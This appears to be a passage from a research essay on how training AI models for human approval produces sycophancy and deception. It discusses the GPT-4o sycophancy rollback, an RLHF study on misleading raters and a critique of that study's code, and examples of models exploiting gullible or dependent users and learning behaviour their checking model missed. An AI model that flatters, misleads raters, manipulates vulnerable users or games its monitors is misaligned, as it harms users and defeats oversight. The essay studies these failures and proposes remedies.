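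Before the launch, OpenAI tried the updated model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the update anyway. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after the rollout finished.

The trial with users measured things like thumbs-up ratings, and training had rewarded the model for the same kind of rating, so the trial was not an independent audit in Kumar and Garrabrant's sense. The expert testers, who used a different standard, were the ones who noticed something wrong.

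Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training on human preferences made models more convincing to people but no more accurate. After this training, paid raters with limited time to check answers approved wrong ones more often, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming.

However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code. On the reading task, the software cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples did not contain enough information to answer the question. The model that scored the answers was not given the story, so it could reward a persuasive argument but could not check it. When they fixed these problems and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.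 They reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the study with people. They accept that training on human feedback can encourage deception, but doubt that this experiment shows how often it happens in standard training.

Williams and colleagues explain why paid raters differ from users. A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can only exploit weaknesses that many raters share, whereas it can adapt to individual users.

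### Keeping human models but limiting the risk

Developers could limit what a system learns about each person. An assistant might know that a programmer wants short explanations without knowing when the programmer is lonely or tired. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) supports learning individual preferences but acknowledges that systems that do this "gain powerful capabilities for manipulation". They might also gradually shift users' preferences to suit someone else's interests. Removing a few sensitive details may not be enough, since Williams and colleagues' model could identify susceptible users without being told that they were gullible. Withholding more would also make the assistant less useful, which follows from Shah's argument.

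Another option is to let the system model people but keep the auditor independent of it. In the transport example, the developers could add a passenger simulation that the system had never encountered. Suppose it passes 90% of good designs and 20% of bad ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to the reviewers'. A design that passes both checks is then good with probability

(0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 0.84,

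compared with 0.53 after the reviewers' approval alone. The simulation helps only as long as its verdicts stay out of training. In Williams and colleagues' booking task, the second model decided which conversations the trained model could learn from, and the trained model ended up with behaviour that the second model tended to miss. The same applies to simulated users, which are poor judges of an assistant that trained with them.

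Developers could also reward results instead of approval, as assistance games do. A booking assistant could earn its reward when the airline confirms the ticket, so lying to the customer would gain it nothing. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* proposed the smaller change of giving much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would discourage only the lies that customers later discover, for example at the airport.

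Some researchers take nearly the opposite view from Kumar and Garrabrant and argue that AI systems would be safer with a better theory of mind. An agent that could recognise a scammer's intentions could refuse to cooperate. An assistant that understood why a user liked an answer could treat the user's rating as evidence of what the user needs instead of as the goal. These researchers also hypothesise that a better theory of mind may help defenders more than attackers, because recognising hostile intent may be easier than keeping up a deception, but they say this still needs to be tested in experiments.

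Williams and colleagues' therapy model shows why the reward matters to this argument. The model could identify users who were too dependent on it. A good counsellor would use that information to take extra care with them, but training had rewarded the model for doing the reverse. Researchers could separate the effect of the reward from the effect of information about users by training copies of one model with different amounts of that information, rewarding some copies for users' approval and others for users' actual outcomes. If more information increased harm only in the copies rewarded for approval, developers would have good reason to change the reward before restricting the system's model of its users.
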